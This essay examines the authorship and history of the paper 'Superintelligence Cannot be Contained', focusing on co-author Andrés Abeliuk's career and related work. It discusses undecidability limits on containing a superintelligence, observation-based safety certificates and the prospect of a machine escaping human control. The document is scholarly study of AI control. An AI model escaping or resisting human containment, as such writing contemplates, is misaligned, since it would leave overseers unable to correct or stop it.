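| Abeliuk | University of Melbourne | Postdoctoral associate | University of Chile |
| Rahwan | MIT Media Lab | Associate professor | Max Planck Institute, Berlin |

Despite the third column, it is doubtful that the group wrote the paper at the Media Lab, since the other two columns show that only Rahwan gave a Media Lab affiliation in 2016 and nobody did in 2021. Fernández Anta, who has since moved to another Madrid institute, spent a sabbatical at the Media Lab in 2016–2017, according to IMDEA Software Institute's *Antonio Fernández*, but he may well have arrived after the preprint was finished. According to the acknowledgements in the journal version, the work predates Coviello's employment at Google. The preprint already gives Google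 as Coviello's affiliation, so the work must have been done before July 2016, but it could have been done in San Diego, at the Media Lab or both.

The overlap in authors was smaller once machine behaviour was named as a field. Rahwan and Cebrian are the only containment authors who also co-wrote *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* or the *Nature* article, and the only ones listed on the MIT Media Lab's project page, *Machine Behavior* (2019). The simplest explanation is that the two wrote the paper with people from their network of collaborators, several of whom spent time in Rahwan's group, and that Rahwan later placed it in a research programme that did not exist when they wrote it.

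### Is undecidability a reason to observe?

The containment paper may still be connected to the study of machine behaviour. If nobody can always deduce from a program's code whether it will do harm, that seems a good reason to run the program and watch it. Rahwan and Cebrian made this argument in a Nautilus essay, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, while both were at the Media Lab. They wrote that Turing and Church had found fundamental limits to verifying that code will always behave as desired, "unless we execute the code, and observe its behavior." They did not mention their containment paper.

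The *Nature* article does not use this argument. The 145 references in its accepted manuscript include neither the containment preprint nor anything by Turing or Church. The authors say that source code may not be enough to predict what a system will do, but the limits they describe are practical. For example, they cite the long proof of the four-colour theorem to show that a correct analysis can be too complex for people to follow.

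I think the *Nautilus* version is only partly right. Running a program can reveal harm but, as the HaltHarm example showed, cannot rule out harm at a later step. A proof can sometimes settle a question that observation can't, as it did for the five-state machine Skelet #1.

Rahwan and Cebrian also hoped that the study of machine behaviour could lead to certificates that an algorithm meets ethical or economic standards. Observation can support such a certificate if the certificate states a failure rate. A machine that does harm in one use out of a thousand has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without doing harm, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 3,000 harmless trials are good evidence that the true rate is lower than one in a thousand, provided that later uses resemble the trials. They can't show that the rate is zero, but they do define the set of cases the error rate applies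 to, which the journal version doesn't do when it mentions an "arbitrarily small" error rate.

Both versions of the containment paper discuss why the proviso is hard to satisfy for a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day and nothing has happened. The researchers doubt that this "practical safety" extends to a superintelligence, because it is harder to make assumptions about the later behaviour of machines that learn. The sentence expressing this doubt is the same in both versions, except that the journal version cites the *Nature* article in support. They use research on machine behaviour as a reason to be cautious about past experience, and do not propose observation as a solution to the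 containment problem.

Observation may also come too late to prevent harm. Rahwan told Quanta that some behaviour appears only over long periods, so people can learn about it only after they deploy the machine. Designers can still correct a news feed at that stage, but a containment strategy has to predict harm before the machine acts.

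## Andrés Abeliuk's part in the paper

Andrés Abeliuk, now an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Chile, was a doctoral student in Melbourne when Rahwan posted the preprint. He is listed as an author on both versions, but it is unclear what he contributed or whether he has ever argued in public that nobody could contain a superintelligence.

### Fifth of six

Alfonseca and colleagues list Abeliuk fifth of six authors in both versions. He would come first in alphabetical order, which theoretical computer scientists often use, so the order may reflect how much each author contributed. Perhaps Alfonseca led the work and Rahwan came last as head of a research group, which would leave Abeliuk with one of the smaller shares. This is a guess, because the six authors don't explain their order.

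Neither version has a contribution statement recording who had the idea, proved the results and wrote the text, so readers can't tell what Abeliuk contributed. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, for comments that helped them put the work in context, and Roberto Moriyón for "deep insight and expertise that greatly assisted the research".

In the preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues thank the Australian government's ICT Centre of Excellence program, along with Spanish and Chinese funders. That program funded National ICT Australia, the institute where Abeliuk and Cebrian had both worked and which later became part of Data61. The 2021 acknowledgements list different Spanish grants but the same Australian one, although neither man still worked in Australia by then. The Australian money probably supported the original research, and may have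 paid for Abeliuk's time, Cebrian's or both.

Abeliuk's co-author Alfonseca answered questions from Motherboard and Synced, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development quoted two other co-authors, Cebrian and Rahwan, in its press release. Abeliuk appears in the release only in a closing list of the other researchers.

### Two affiliations in one month

That press release, dated 11 January 2021, lists Abeliuk's affiliation as the University of Southern California, while the journal's title page, from the same month, lists the University of Chile. He changed jobs that year, so both affiliations were reasonable.

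There are two published outlines of his career, a profile from Chile's national research agency, ANID's *Andrés Jonathan Abeliuk Kimelman*, and his own homepage, *About me*. They agree about the move to Chile but not about the years before it:

| | ANID | *About me* |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, University of Melbourne | Completed 2017 | 2013–2017 |
| Postdoctoral position, MIT | 2016–2017 | 2017–2019 |
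| Research scientist, University of Southern California | 2018–2021 | 2019–2021 |
| Assistant professor, University of Chile | From 2021 | From 2021 |

By either set of dates, he was in California in June 2020, when the authors submitted the journal version. Most likely he or a co-author put his new address on the final text, while the press office used the old one. The title page is inconsistent about addresses. It gives Coviello's from before he joined Google, but for Abeliuk it gives a university he joined more than four years after the preprint appeared.

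The disagreement about when Abeliuk joined MIT matters more for the history of the paper. If ANID is right, he may have joined Rahwan's Scalable Cooperation group within months of the preprint. If his homepage is right, he joined in 2017. The preprint gives Melbourne as his address, so he probably did his part of the work before he worked for Rahwan. Cebrian is more likely than Rahwan to have been his connection to the paper, because Cebrian's unit of Data61 was also in Melbourne and the two had already written at least two papers together.

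### Algorithms, crowds and cultural markets

Abeliuk's first research was on algorithms. According to an older version of his homepage, *About me*, he worked with Gonzalo Navarro at the University of Chile on compressed data structures for finding patterns in biological data. Two of his early papers are about compressed suffix trees. A suffix tree is an index of all the endings of a text that lets a program find any pattern without rereading the whole text. The index normally takes much more memory than the text, so researchers try to compress it while keeping searches fast.

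ANID also lists the analysis of algorithms and complexity theory among his fields. Complexity theory is about how much time and memory a problem requires. Students of it normally also learn the basics of the related field of computability theory, including the halting problem.

His first known paper with Cebrian is about crowdsourcing, in which an organisation opens a task to anyone who wants to help. This openness also lets rivals steal or sabotage the results with little effort. Oishi, Cebrian and colleagues (2014), in *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game*, modelled repeated meetings between the same competitors. They checked all 4,096 strategies that depend only on the opponent's last action and found 16 that were evolutionarily stable under some conditions, meaning that a few players could not gain by switching to another strategy. Repeated meetings could make the players better off overall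 if attacks took little effort and did little damage.

The other paper came from his doctoral research on markets for cultural products such as songs, where buyers copy one another and so make hits hard to predict. In *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015) designed a policy for presenting products based on their quality, their appeal, their position on the page and the influence of earlier buyers. They proved that it is more profitable on average than any policy that hides what other people chose. Abeliuk wrote the paper with Cebrian and his two doctoral advisers, Pascal Van Hentenryck and Gerardo Berbeglia. Cebrian did not co-write a 2017 paper on the same subject, listed on Webis' *Andrés Abeliuk*, but Kristina Lerman, with whom Abeliuk later worked in California, did.

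So by the time of the preprint, Abeliuk had experience proving theorems and working with Cebrian. He could easily have drafted or checked the containment proof, but the proof is a few lines long and uses a method that Alfonseca called standard, so it required no rare skill that would identify its author. Abeliuk could just as easily have worked on the literature, the busy beavers or the argument about ordinary software.

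### A model of moral judgement

Between the two versions, Abeliuk worked with Rahwan on a different problem about machines that can harm people. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tried to infer people's moral values from a few of their decisions. Abeliuk was third of seven authors and Rahwan last, and all seven gave MIT as their affiliation.

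The data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a driverless car should do in an emergency. A session has 13 dilemmas with two possible outcomes each. In one, the car's brakes have failed. It can continue and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the child and two adults inside the car.

Kim and colleagues describe each outcome by listing who survives. They start with 24 numbers, which cover twenty kinds of character and factors such as the traffic light, and convert them into 18 more abstract features, such as *young*, *old* or *doctor*. Each person has a weight for every feature. The value *u* of an outcome is the sum of the weights of the features present, counted once for every character who has them. The probability that the person chooses to swerve is then

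P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵁ), where U = *u*(swerve) − *u*(stay).

If a person values both outcomes equally, U is 0 and the probability is one half. If U is 2, it is about 0.88.

Thirteen answers provide little information for estimating 18 weights. The model therefore treats each person as a member of a group, such as a country, and assumes that individual weights vary around the group's average. It also estimates which weights tend to go together. For instance, a culture that values infants highly probably values pregnancy highly too. One person's answers therefore help estimate the values of others.

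To test this, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 decisions of 10,000 randomly chosen visitors. They fitted the model to eight decisions from each person in samples of 4 to 128 people, then used it to predict the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. One attached weights directly to the characters, another used the abstract features but gave everybody the same weights, and the last estimated each person's weights separately. They report that the full model predicted decisions better than all three, and that its accuracy rose as the sample grew. The model that estimated each person's weights separately did not become more accurate with a larger sample.

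The model's estimates were also related to response times, which the model had not used. In 22,451 decisions by 1,727 people in the United States, respondents tended to take longer when the model's estimated probability of swerving was close to one half. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model captures how hard a dilemma is.

This research has less in common with the containment paper than its subject suggests. Visitors to Moral Machine know exactly who will die in each case and have to weigh the deaths, whereas the containment proof assumes that everyone knows what counts as harm and deals with predicting whether it will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues also consider programmed ethical principles very useful for "ordinary" AI such as driverless cars, but unsuitable for controlling a superintelligence. Abeliuk could therefore co-author both papers without contradicting himself.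 The moral model appeared 18 months after the preprint, so it can't explain why he became an author of the earlier work.

### A later impossibility result

Abeliuk continued to work with Cebrian and Rahwan after the journal version appeared. All three are co-authors of a 2024 paper on dating algorithms, according to the department's list, *Publications of Andrés Abeliuk by year*. Another paper with Cebrian is much closer to the containment proof. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) examines whether anyone can determine which language model produced a given text, for example in a disinformation campaign.

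They treat everything a model could output as a formal language, meaning a set of strings, and apply a theory called identification in the limit. A learner sees more and more strings from an unknown language and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right answer. E. Mark Gold, who introduced the idea in 1967, proved that this is impossible for some families of languages, such as one that includes every finite language and a single infinite one. A learner that can identify every finite language will fail on the infinite one if new strings arrive slowly enough, with many repetitions, because it will keep guessing one finite language after another.

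Cebrian and colleagues show that certain classes of language models have the same problem if their abilities overlap, so that the models cannot be identified from their output alone. They also estimate the practical difficulty. According to Abeliuk's research page, *Research & Publications*, the number of possible sources doubles about every half year, and tracing one year of American AI output would take 200 years of non-stop supercomputing. "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" gives no calculation for its claim of practical impossibility.

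So Abeliuk has at least twice helped to write a paper that uses the theory of computation to show limits on AI safety measures. This makes it somewhat more plausible that he worked on the theory in the containment paper. But Cebrian also co-wrote both papers, and either he or Telle may have supplied the theory in the later one.

### What Abeliuk has said in public

Abeliuk discussed superintelligence at least once outside the containment paper, though very briefly, in a history of AI he wrote with his colleague Claudio Gutiérrez. It was published in *Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the AI issue of their department's magazine, Revista Bits de Ciencia, and runs from Ada Lovelace's program of 1842 to modern neural networks. In a section on the limitations of AI, they discuss the cost of computing, the need for large and representative data sets, and the difficulty of understanding how a neural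 network reaches a decision. They don't mention undecidability, although the journal version of the containment paper had appeared the same year.

Superintelligence comes up at the end, as the last of six ethical topics. Abeliuk and Gutiérrez ask what rights and duties "these robots" will have, who is responsible for developing and using them, and what decisions about human affairs people will let them make. They cite the containment paper here but do not repeat its conclusion or answer their questions. The question about permitted decisions seems to assume that people could set limits, which is hard to reconcile with the title of the paper they cite. But one line of a list is weak evidence, and Gutiérrez may have written it.

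Abeliuk's other public work is mostly about how existing algorithms affect people. He wrote an article on bias on social networks, *Sesgos algorítmicos en las redes sociales*, for a later issue of the magazine, and has studied how well language models simulate the survey answers of Chileans. In 2021 the newspaper El Mercurio included him in its annual list of 100 young leaders. Cenia, Chile's national AI centre, reported the award and quoted him saying that his papers are "read almost exclusively by my peers". Cenia did not mention the containment paper in its report, though the paper had made international headlines that January.

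The paper is also missing from the selected publications on his research page, but that selection goes back only to 2022. ANID's profile and his department's list both include it.

A few web searches found no interview or article in which Abeliuk says whether a superintelligence could be controlled. He may have discussed it in Chilean newspapers or broadcasts that the searches missed. His clearest published position on AI risk is probably the call for "proactive governance" that he, Cebrian and Telle make in the attribution paper. That call concerns people who use language models for untraceable attacks, not a machine that escapes human control.

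His co-authors' statements to the press are no substitute, because he does not appear to have endorsed them publicly.
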